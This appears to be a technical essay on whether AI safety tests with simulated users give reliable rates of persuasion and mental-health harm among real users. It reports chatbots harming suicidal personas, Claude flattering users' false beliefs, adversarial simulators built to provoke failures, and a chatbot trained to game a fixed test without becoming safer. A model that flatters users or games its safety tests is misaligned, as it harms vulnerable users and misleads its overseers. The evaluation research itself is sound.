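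The bot runs on rules rather than a language model, so its 2% figure is weak evidence of how a typical simulated user would respond. But evaluators who make a simulated user more sceptical to correct for its agreeableness could make the same kind of error.

A simulated susceptibility rate is therefore specific to the persuader and simulator used. The rate among people could be higher or lower, and the simulated rate doesn't show which.

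## From simulated conversations to a rate of harm among real users

Even an accurate persuasion rate would not be a harm rate, because people can accept a chatbot's bad advice without acting on it, or act on it without being harmed. Most users also never have the kind of conversation that a safety test simulates.

Suppose the harm falls mainly on one vulnerable group. The share of all users whom a chatbot harms in a month is then roughly

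H = v × e × h

Here v is the share of users who are vulnerable, e is the share of vulnerable users who meet the harmful behaviour during that month, and h is the share of those exposed users who act on it or take it to heart and end up worse off than they would have been without it. The formula is one term of the weighted sum for any rate, with the group's probability of harm split into exposure (e) and injury (h).

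Tests with simulated users usually set v and e to 1, because every persona is vulnerable and every conversation turns to the dangerous topic. Evaluators can't observe h directly, because a simulated user has no health that could be harmed. They use a substitute, such as a questionnaire that the simulated user fills in or a judge model's label.

### A simulated patient's questionnaire

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) used questionnaires to test four popular characters on Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional personalities. The characters included a demon, the Joker and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. GPT-4o played nine patients, three each with depression, delusions and psychosis. Each patient had eight ten-round conversations with each character in each of two dialogue styles, for a total of 576.

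The simulated patients took a standard clinical test before and after each conversation. Qiu and colleagues counted a patient as deteriorated if the score worsened by any amount.

| Dialogue style | Depression | Delusions | Psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meow (quick and witty) | 34% | 92% | 48% |
| Roar (more strategic) | 45% | 95% | 40% |

The study's headline result, deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations, is the lowest of these six averages. The rate across all 576 conversations is 59%.

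The test for depression was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Clinicians treat a rise of five points as meaningful. With that cutoff, the rate in the Roar style falls from 45% to 10%. Seven of the ten remaining cases came from conversations with the character Alex Volkov, whose rate was 29.2%. Qiu and colleagues report 9.4% for the same character and style in a later experiment and don't explain the difference.

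There are two reasons to doubt that even the stricter figure measures injury. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, so a real person's answers should hardly change during a ten-round chat. GPT-4o also had the transcript in its prompt when it took the second test, so it may have raised the score only because the text was gloomy.

Qiu and colleagues report no control condition, such as a chat with a harmless character, to show how much scores would rise regardless of the character. For delusions, seven of the eight combinations of character and style had rates above 90%. Since such different characters all produced rates near the maximum, much of the result probably comes from the simulated patients or the test.

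### Harmful replies are not injuries

Other evaluators label the chatbot's replies rather than the user's condition. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, wrote six suicidal personas, from a teenager to an elderly person, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and the other with a plan. Gemma 3, an open Google model, played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns with eight chatbot configurations. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as playing down the risk or taking the place of professional care.

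Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one of these behaviours in 46.7% of its conversations and GPT-5.5 in 48.3%. Counting only conversations with five or more instances lowers the figures to 10.0% and 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 instances per conversation, or about 7 per 100 replies. The same Claude Sonnet 5 transcripts could therefore produce a headline figure of 47%, 10% or 7%. Liao and colleagues interpret the 46.7% as isolated misjudgements rather than systematic harm.

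Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check GPT-5.4's labels. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did compare its judge model with 27 clinicians, who gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. The judge's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores for the same reply correlated at only 0.41.

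The judge was about as good as another clinician, but clinicians disagree a lot. Averaging over many conversations removes much of this noise from a comparison between chatbots, but not from a harm rate, because each conversation has to fall on one side of a cutoff. Both the clinicians and the judge also rated text without knowing what would happen to a person who read it.

Developers' own reports have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card includes the same kind of test. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the first card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that he cares more about whether a reply helps or harms the user than about whether it violates a policy. The compliance rate doesn't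 measure this, because a compliant reply can still leave someone feeling dismissed and many violations will harm nobody.

### How often real users meet the behaviour

Many of these simulated users also try to make the chatbot fail. OpenAI calls its simulations "adversarial". In EmoAgent, a separate program steered conversations towards sensitive subjects to probe for weaknesses. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to stay in character while planning messages likely to produce a safety failure. It played 30 kinds of user, combining conditions such as mania with aims such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each conversation ended when the simulator judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns.

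The rate of harm per conversation depends heavily on the number of replies. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, about 40% of ten-turn conversations will contain a harmful reply (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A real user who asks only one question faces a 5% chance.

The chatbot's replies also depend on what the user writes. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations containing a seriously concerning reply, wrote a calmer version of the user message just before the first such reply, and generated the reply again. The new replies were much less concerning. A simulator that escalates more readily than real users do would therefore elicit too many harmful replies, even from an accurately tested chatbot.

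A model can fail far more often on difficult tests than in ordinary use, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show. On conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke the harassment policy. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write the final reply in a broadly representative set of real conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially break that policy. The first rate is about 300 times the second. Neither test used simulated users, so the difference comes mainly from which conversations OpenAI selected. OpenAI calls the second method experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but the bias would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

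*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results with real use for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Ash's failure rates on published test prompts about suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4% to 11.27% across tests. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed three cases where a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, a rate of 0.015%.

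That comparison favours Ash in several ways. The tests left out the separate safety classifiers that protect real users, and the 11.27% figure covers direct answers to questions about suicide, including low-risk ones. Clinicians read only conversations that a judge model had flagged and the classifiers had not, so they couldn't find cases that both had missed. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The same three failures are 0.38% of the conversations the judge flagged, 25 times their share of all conversations, so anyone comparing a simulated rate with a real one has to choose between those denominators.

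### Users, conversations and weeks

Two developers have published rates from ordinary chatbot use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", which means that a user ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values.

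| What the developer counted | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Severe vulnerability (Anthropic) | about 0.3% | Conversations |
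| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality (Anthropic) | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Signs that such a distortion actually occurred (Anthropic) | 0.048% | Conversations |

These rates can't be ranked because their denominators differ. If 1,000 users each have ten conversations of five messages in a week, and one user writes five alarming messages across two conversations, the rate is 0.1% of users, 0.02% of conversations or 0.01% of messages. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

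The rate of harm also depends on the period it covers. OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning could correspond to a yearly rate anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users show signs every week, to about 7.5%, if every user has the same independent chance each week.

Signs of distress also don't show that the system caused harm. A person may be suicidal before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may help them, hurt them or change nothing. OpenAI's percentages are therefore estimates of something like v, the share of users at risk. Treating them as a harm rate would mean counting every crisis a user mentions as one the chatbot caused.

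Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring harm because they separate conversations that could distort a user's beliefs from those that seem to have done so. In the second kind, for example, a user might adopt a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed and then act on it. But Claude most often distorted reality by flattering beliefs that the user already held. Some of those users would presumably have acted on their beliefs anyway, and a transcript can't show how many.

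They consider the 0.048% a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely come back to tell it. But classification errors can raise or lower the figure. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, false alarms would make up about two-fifths of the 0.048%. The check against human labels, in which over 95% of ratings were within one severity level, isn't precise enough to rule that out. OpenAI warns of the same problem in its own estimates and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

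### Turning 34% into a share of all users

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and a developer takes EmoAgent's lowest average, 34%, as the share of them whom the chatbot harms. The developer would estimate that it harms

0.01 × 0.34 = 0.34% of all users

If the true share among vulnerable users is 2%, the answer is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of all users

The estimate is then 17 times too high. With 100 million users, the developer would expect 340,000 injured people instead of the real 20,000. The true share could be 2% if, for example, a fifth of vulnerable users encountered the harmful behaviour and a tenth of those came to harm (0.2 × 0.1). Both inputs are invented, and measuring real ones would require following actual users over time and comparing them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

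| Vulnerable share of users | Harmed share of vulnerable users | Harmed share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% (any rise in the score) | 0.34% |
| 1% | 10% (a rise of five points) | 0.10% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

Changing EmoAgent's cutoff alone would lower the estimate by a factor of more than three, although the 10% comes from the other dialogue style. The last row shows that the definition of "vulnerable" matters just as much. A rate measured on severely ill personas applies only to equally ill users. A broader definition includes more people, but the added people are at lower risk, so a developer who counts more users as vulnerable must also lower the harm rate applied to them.

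The calculation also assumes that the chatbot never harms anyone outside the vulnerable group. If it harmed 0.02% of the other 99% of users, the true total would double to about 0.04%. A test that uses only vulnerable personas would miss half of the harmed users, so a simulated rate may not be an overestimate.

### Finding failures before release

Defenders of these tests can fairly say that forecasting a rate was never their main purpose. The tests avoid the ethical problems of experiments on real people, and they can reveal what a chatbot is capable of. A single transcript in which a chatbot encourages a simulated user's manic plans shows that it can do so, and the developer can fix the problem before release.

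The tests do find such problems. Liao and colleagues found that some companion chatbots got worse when a simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, which is when a safe reply matters most. In their tests, Grok 4.3 fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still showed five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5%, so testing only for recognition would have missed those behaviours.

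For this purpose, the simulated user only has to write messages that a real person might plausibly send. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots talk to distressed teenagers, clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped check whether the simulated replies sounded realistic. The clinicians recruited by Weilnhammer and colleagues judged 80% of the exchanges they reviewed to be broadly plausible or genuine. But a message can be realistic even if only one user in a million would send it.

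Difficult tests can also show whether a new version is safer. OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version on hard test conversations and separately estimated the improvement in real use.

| Topic | Test failures before | Test failures after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
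| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests got the direction right each time and the size of the improvement roughly right. But their failure rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built two of these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average use. Choosing those cases may also make the update look like a bigger improvement than it was, because a new model with different weaknesses would do better on the old model's worst cases even if it were no safer overall.

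The methods that make a test good at finding failures also make its failure rate a poor estimate of harm among real users. An evaluator looking for failures should choose the most vulnerable personas, raise the most dangerous topics and keep pushing, but each of these choices raises the rate by an unknown amount. Weilnhammer and colleagues accept that their results compare chatbots and do not predict what will happen to individual users, but they also call the results a "risk floor", meaning that the real risk is at least that high. That would follow only if real conversations were at least as dangerous as those in which Claude was used to try to make the chatbot fail.

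A low simulated rate would not be a reliable upper limit on harm among real users either. Thirty profiles can't cover every kind of crisis, and simulated users who differ too little from one another will seldom produce the rare, extreme reactions in which the worst injuries occur.

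## How the errors distort thresholds in risk decisions

An inaccurate rate still leads to the right decision if it falls on the same side of the decision threshold as the true rate. If a developer adds safeguards whenever a system persuades more than 5% of users, a simulated rate of 30% leads to the right decision when the true rate is 10%, but to unnecessary safeguards when it is 3%. How much the errors matter therefore depends on where developers set their thresholds and whether those thresholds are numerical.

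### Manipulation in the safety frameworks

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when its most capable models need extra safeguards, includes a threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the threshold in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and gives no percentage or effect size for it.

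Google also uses alert thresholds, meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. They may draw on test results, expert judgement and other information. In its description of these tests, Google doesn't say whether they involve people or simulated users.

Google DeepMind does run manipulation studies on people, but the definition of the critical level doesn't include a score from such a study. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that, according to a company representative, the new manipulation evaluations include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI, with "explicit steering" or with "non-explicit steering". Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, test behaviour and debrief the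 participants. They study both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded persuasion and three other risk categories from "low" to "critical". Only models that scored "high" or lower after safeguards could be developed further (OpenAI, 2025), so a persuasion grade could have stopped a model's development. The GPT-4.5 report, which includes two games against simulated targets, dates from this period, but the timing doesn't show how much the games influenced the grade.

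In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three other kinds of capability. OpenAI now handles persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

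These replacements are rules and monitoring, not measured levels. For example, under the Model Spec, models are now supposed to help users make their own decisions (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the framework may change again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

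OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, publicly summarizes the company's safety measures under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, so the document has neither a number nor a description that could serve as a manipulation threshold. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring real use after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

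The same document does contain figures for severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Converting a susceptibility rate into deaths or dollars of damage requires knowing what people do after they are persuaded.

None of these documents ties a decision to a simulated susceptibility rate, so the thresholds in the rest of this section are hypothetical. They are still plausible, because Google's alert thresholds may draw on test results, and OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier for the risks it does measure before release. A developer who used simulated users to set such levels for persuasion would run into several problems.

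### One simulated result, several possible human effects

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any system that moves people by an effect size (d) of 0.5 or more. The developer tests a new system on simulated people built from surveys and interviews, and measures a d of 1.5. It knows that simulated effects are inflated and wants to know what effect size to expect in real people.

Park and colleagues compared simulations with people in five experiments, and people clearly reacted in four. Each of the four gives a different inflation ratio for this type of simulation, so the answer depends on which ratio is used.

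| Experiment | Inflation ratio | Human d if the simulated d is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Typist | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| Peacemaking | 5.8 | 0.26 |
| Bonus | 7.3 | 0.21 |

If the developer divides by the median ratio of 4.9, the estimate is 0.31, which seems well below 0.5. But if the new test inflates effects only as much as the medication experiment did, the human effect is 0.75 and the system needs safeguards. The developer can't tell from the simulated result alone which ratio applies.

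The highest ratio is questionable because participants in the bonus experiment each answered questions about both situations, whereas the other experiments compared separate groups. Without it, the range narrows to 0.26 to 0.75, which still includes the threshold.

For a human threshold T, a simulated result clearly puts the human rate below T only if it is less than 2.0 × T, and clearly above T only if it is more than 7.3 × T. If T is 0.5, those limits are 1.0 and 3.65. A result between them is compatible with either decision.

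Even that is optimistic, because four experiments can't establish the lowest and highest possible ratios. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for the ratio in one more experiment runs from about 0.6 to 34. A simulated d of 1.5 could then correspond to a human d from 0.04 to 2.6. The experiments also used short fixed texts, so the ratio could differ for a long conversation with a chatbot.

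### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the simulated result is above the threshold and the human effect is below it. A miss is the reverse. Park and colleagues' experiments show how both can happen. The last column of the table gives the simulated effect divided by the median ratio.

| Experiment | People | Simulated people | Simulated people, divided by 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacemaking | 0.90 | 5.18 | 1.06 |
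| Medication | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Bonus | 0.37 | 2.71 | 0.55 |
| Typist | 0.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 |
| Stranger | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the raw simulated effects trigger four alarms. Three are false, because only the peacemaking effect is that large among people. Dividing them all by 4.9 removes two of the false alarms but leaves the one for the bonus experiment.

With a threshold of 0.4, dividing by the median also creates a miss. The medication effect is 0.41 among people, but the adjusted simulated effect is 0.17. The bonus experiment still produces a false alarm. This test favors the adjustment, because the median comes from the same five experiments. The typist estimate is exactly right only because that experiment's ratio is the median.

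Which error is worse depends on what each one costs. Let p be the probability that the human effect is above the threshold, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M)

In the example with a simulated d of 1.5, one of the four ratios gives a human effect above 0.5, so a very rough estimate of p is 25%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%, and the developer should add safeguards. If a miss is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33%, and the developer should not add them. A developer who only compares 0.31 with 0.5 ignores how bad each error would be.

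False alarms can also lead to misses later. When a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may respond by updating the threshold. That makes sense if the tests are sound. But a developer whose simulator keeps producing false alarms could raise the threshold each time, until a dangerous system no longer triggers it.

Following up an alarm with a human study may not help if the developer uses the simulated effect to decide how many people to recruit, because the exaggeration that caused the alarm can also make the study too small. For the medication experiment, the interview simulations suggest recruiting 20 people per condition, but detecting the real effect requires 94. A study with 20 per condition would miss the effect about three times in four, and the developer would then probably dismiss the alarm.

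### Exaggeration as a safety margin

If simulated people are easier to persuade than real ones, one could argue that testing on them is at least cautious, because a system that passes should be safe for real people.

This would work only if the simulator always exaggerated, and it doesn't. In the stranger experiment, simulations built from survey answers reacted in the opposite direction from the published result. Some models playing Reddit users also counted far fewer replies as persuasive than the real users did.

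A simulator can have the right median inflation ratio and still miss an effect completely. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers, its median ratio was 1.0. The ratios in the individual experiments were 2.0 for medication, 1.2 for the typist, 1.0 for peacemaking, 0.9 for the stranger and 0 for the bonus, where the model predicted no difference but people had a d of 0.37. A version trained with only demographic information completely missed three of the four clear effects. Both models had learned from answers to these same experiments, so they are unlikely to be more dependable on a new one.

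The margin is also least dependable for severe outcomes. In the earlier example of compressed variation, about 0.01% of simulated people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 4% of real people. If the developer's threshold were 1% of users moving that far, the simulated rate would be a hundredth of the threshold, while the true rate would be four times the threshold. Google's critical level concerns substantial changes in belief and behaviour, so a test for it would have to measure large shifts like these.

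Simulated people may overreact to safeguards as well. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, labels that rated the accuracy of headlines affected Llama's simulated readers about eight times as much as real readers. A developer who tested such labels on that model would greatly overestimate how much they protect people.

Suppose a chatbot persuades 20% of real users and 40% of simulated ones, and the developer's limit is 10%. A warning message reduces the real rate by a fifth, to 16%, and the simulated rate by four-fifths, to 8%. The simulator overstates the danger without the warning and understates it with the warning, so the system passes a test it should fail.

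Under its general rules for capability tests, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts might achieve more. That is reasonable for hacking tests in which a model breaks into a realistic system. But a persuasion test with simulated targets may overestimate a model's ability as well as underestimate it, because success with a simulated target doesn't show that the model can persuade a person.

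OpenAI also uses some tests to rule out that a model has reached a new tier. A low simulated susceptibility rate can't rule this out either, because the simulator may have failed to reproduce the effect.

### Replacing the simulator

Thresholds are most useful when developers can apply them to one system after another. That requires the simulated users to stay the same, but developers regularly replace their language models. Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations with GPT-4o and later with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same experiments and participants.

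| Experiment | People | GPT-4o | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 divided by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.7 |
| Bonus | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.84 | 2.1 |
| Peacemaking | 0.90 | 2.99 | 4.70 | 1.6 |
| Typist | 0.33 | 2.97 | 1.73 | 0.6 |

Suppose the threshold is a simulated d of 2.0. With GPT-4o, the typist text is above it and the bonus text is below it. With Opus 5.5, the bonus text is above it and the typist text is below it, even though the texts and the people whose reactions the simulations were supposed to predict are the same.

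The prompts differed between the two models, so the model may not be the only cause. This makes little difference to developers, because they often change the prompt when they upgrade to a new simulator.

Replacing the simulator can also create a false trend. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot every year, and its effect on people stays the same. If the simulator changed between two tests as it did for the bonus experiment, the simulated effect would more than double, from 1.34 to 2.84, and the developer might conclude that the chatbot had become much more manipulative. If the change resembled the one in the typist experiment, the developer might credit new safeguards with an improvement that never happened.

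The developer could run the old and new simulators side by side and convert the old results to the new scale, but a single conversion factor wouldn't work because the values in the last column of the table range from 0.6 to 2.1. A factor of 1.7 would be right for the medication experiment but nearly three times too high for the typist experiment.

Keeping the old simulator avoids these jumps, but it isn't always possible. Park and colleagues warn that Opus 5.5 is a closed model whose behaviour may change between versions, so outside evaluators depend on the company that runs it. Real users also change. If people learn to recognise a chatbot's tricks, a simulator several years old would still produce users who fall for them.

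### A threshold on the simulator's own scale

Even if a simulated d of 1.5 can't be converted into a human effect, a developer could perhaps still use simulated d to set a threshold, as long as a larger human effect always produces a larger simulated d. The developer could fix one simulator, one prompt and one set of personas, and decide that any system with a simulated d above, say, 2.0 needs safeguards.

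This works only if larger simulated effects reliably go with larger human ones, and some evidence suggests they do. Across Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects in the survey and interview simulations correlated at 0.92 with the human effects. With only five experiments, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. For the GPT-4o interview simulations, the correlation was 0.68.

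Much of the high correlation comes from the two extremes. For both real and simulated users, the peacemaking effect was the largest and the stranger effect was close to zero. In the other three experiments, people reacted about equally strongly, with effects between 0.33 and 0.41, while the simulated effects ranged from 0.81 to 2.71. With a threshold of 2.0, a developer would add safeguards for the bonus text but not for the medication text, even though the medication text affected people slightly more. A developer can use the simulator to tell a strong effect from none, but would probably place a threshold in the middle, where the simulator's ranking is least reliable.

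Simulated effects can also approach the maximum possible value. In the typist experiment, the gap between the two groups of demographic simulations was almost 100 percentage points, so a stronger text could hardly have widened it. If a moderately manipulative chatbot already persuades nearly every simulated user, the test can't distinguish it from a much more dangerous one.

Using a fixed simulator also lets developers optimise against it. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, ordinary simulated targets moved further in response to a bare assertion than to GPT-5's arguments. A developer could therefore lower a chatbot's score by training it to avoid bare assertions, without changing the arguments that persuade people. The system would pass the threshold without becoming safer, and the developer might not notice.

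Even with a reliable ranking, the developer still has to choose a threshold. They could require new systems to score no higher than a system already in use. The developer could then compare scores without knowing what they mean for real people. But this assumes that the older system is acceptably safe, which its simulated score can't establish. Like any such comparison, it also assumes that the simulator's errors affect both systems equally.

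The alternative is to choose the number from human results, for example by finding the simulated score that corresponds to a human effect of 0.5. Even with a threshold on the simulator's own scale, the developer would then need experiments on both people and simulated people with the same kind of system. Those experiments would have to cover effects on both sides of the threshold and be repeated whenever the simulator changed.

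## Correcting simulated rates with human data

A developer who wants a simulated rate to hold for real users needs data from people. The developer can put the data into the prompts, train the simulator on them, or use them afterwards to adjust the result. How well this works depends mostly on whether the data come from the test the developer wants to correct.

### More information about each person

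The simplest remedy is a richer persona. Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which simulations differ from people, including shifted averages, compressed variation, overly strong correlations and inflated effect sizes. Prompts that included both survey answers and an interview reduced the error by 46% to 64% relative to demographic prompts on seven of these measures, but did not reduce it on the eighth, hyper-rationality in economic games. The median reduction across all eight was 53.5%, compared with 40% for survey answers alone and 42% for interviews alone.

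Removing half of a large error can leave a large error, and even the best prompts still exaggerated effects about fivefold.

Richer personas also cost money. Each of the 1,052 participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. A shorter interview might do nearly as well. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of people's survey answers, compared with 69.4% for the full interview. But that result is about attitudes, and a shorter interview might do less to correct simulated reactions to a message.

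People's answers to the question being studied are more useful than background information about them. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on 200 participants' answers to a survey question, then used the trees to predict other people's answers from their demographics and other survey responses. The predictions were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as those from the simulations that used a two-hour interview with each person. A developer with money for 200 participants would therefore probably learn more by having them talk to the chatbot than by interviewing them about their lives.

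### Training on answers to the same experiments

Fine-tuning uses human answers more directly. Park and colleagues split their participants into five groups and trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on four groups at a time. The model learned to produce each person's responses, including those in the experiments, from that person's interview and survey answers. It then simulated the people in the remaining group.

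This correction brought the median inflation ratio down to 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.4), but the ratios for individual experiments ranged from 0 to 2.0.

The test used new people but the same experiments. For example, before predicting how a new person would react to the typist scenario, the model had learned from about 840 other people's reactions to it. Anyone with 840 human answers can calculate the effect directly, without a simulator. Fine-tuning would save a developer work only if the corrected model were also accurate for new messages or new chatbots, and Park and colleagues caution that their model does not generalise to new studies.

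Summaries of such corrections can be very misleading. The version trained with only demographic information missed most of the clear effects, and its median inflation ratio was 0.0. By the formula that Park and colleagues use for all their measures, this closes 86% of the gap, because 0 is much nearer to 1 than 8.2 is. But a simulator that predicts no effect is useless for finding dangerous persuasion, and arguably worse than one that exaggerates.

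Fine-tuning can also replace one error with its opposite. In the public goods game, the prompted simulations gave less than people did, while the fine-tuned model gave more, contributing 90% of its money compared with people's 74%. A test in which a simulated target decides whether to hand over money could change in the same way, from too few payments to too many.

### One factor for every result

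A developer could also keep the simulator unchanged and multiply every simulated effect by a fixed number below 1, called a shrinkage factor. This makes sense if simulated effects are roughly proportional to human ones.

Five experiments by Park and colleagues give some support for that. Simulated effect sizes correlated with human ones at 0.91 to 0.94 for every type of prompt except the purely demographic one. The demographic correlation was only 0.05 because of the d of 32 in the typist experiment, and it rises to 0.87 if Cohen's h is used for the two yes-or-no experiments. With only five experiments, the confidence intervals are very wide, and leaving out the peacemaking experiment would lower the correlation for survey and interview simulations from 0.92 to 0.68.

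Larger collections show a similar pattern. Hullman and colleagues describe two comparisons of simulated and human effects. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.5 across 156 studies, and Hewitt and colleagues found one of roughly 0.85 across 70 survey experiments. Models overestimated the effects in both. Small effects are the hardest to predict. In the first collection, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. In another study, of 12 causal relationships in social situations such as bargaining, a model predicted the right direction for 10, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

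Park and colleagues' five experiments allow a test of how well a shrinkage factor works on an experiment that was not used to fit it. Fitting the factor by least squares to four experiments and applying it to the fifth, for each experiment in turn, gives a factor of 0.17 or 0.18 every time. For the survey and interview simulations, this cuts the average error in d from 1.7 to 0.10. Using the average human effect from the other four experiments as the estimate, without the simulations, would give an error of about 0.25, so the simulations do add information.

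A shrinkage factor assumes constant inflation, so it fails in the same way as dividing by the median ratio, although the average hides this. It gives a medication effect of 0.14 instead of 0.41. It also can't correct an effect in the wrong direction, such as the one the survey simulations produced in the stranger experiment.

A correction factor for effect sizes doesn't work for rates either. In the earlier example of compressed variation, the simulated rate at a cutoff of 5 points would have to shrink by about a third and the rate at 20 points would have to double, even though both come from the same simulated conversations.

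### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A developer with no human results for the test itself might check whether the simulated users give realistic answers in general, and trust the measured effects if they do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this approach with a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants saw one of 11 interventions, such as a message about the scientific consensus, or no intervention. The experiment measured their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to do a tedious task that led to trees being planted.

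Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated each participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views. Li and Ji compared them with two conventional regressions fitted to human answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person, slightly more than the regressions' 23 to 24. But when estimating the effect of an intervention, the models were off by about 9 points on average, more than twice the regressions' 4.4.

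Simulated answers can be inaccurate while the estimated effect is accurate, or the reverse, because an effect is a difference between two groups. If every simulated person's answer is 15 points too high, with or without the message, the errors cancel and the effect is correct. If the answers are correct without the message and 5 points too high with it, the average error is much smaller, but the effect is 5 points too high.

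Li and Ji then looked for a better prompt as a developer without human results would have to, by trying several on people who had seen no intervention and keeping those that looked promising. The most realistic prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. It made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

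Another prompt told the model to work out the person's environmental values and beliefs before predicting their answers. This did not consistently make the answers more realistic, but it improved the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations. The table compares the prompts, and its correlations are from GPT-4o-mini.

| | Correlation between belief and action | Errors in the effects |
|---|---|---|
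| People | 0.11 | – |
| Profile only | 0.39 | Starting point |
| Profile and six similar people | 0.49 | Larger in 8 of 9 cases |
| Profile and reasoning about values | 0.75 | Smaller in 8 of 9 cases |

Among human participants, belief in climate change was only weakly related to doing the task. The relationship was far too strong in all the simulations, and strongest with the prompt that gave the most accurate effects. A developer who used this correlation to test realism would therefore have rejected the best of the three prompts.

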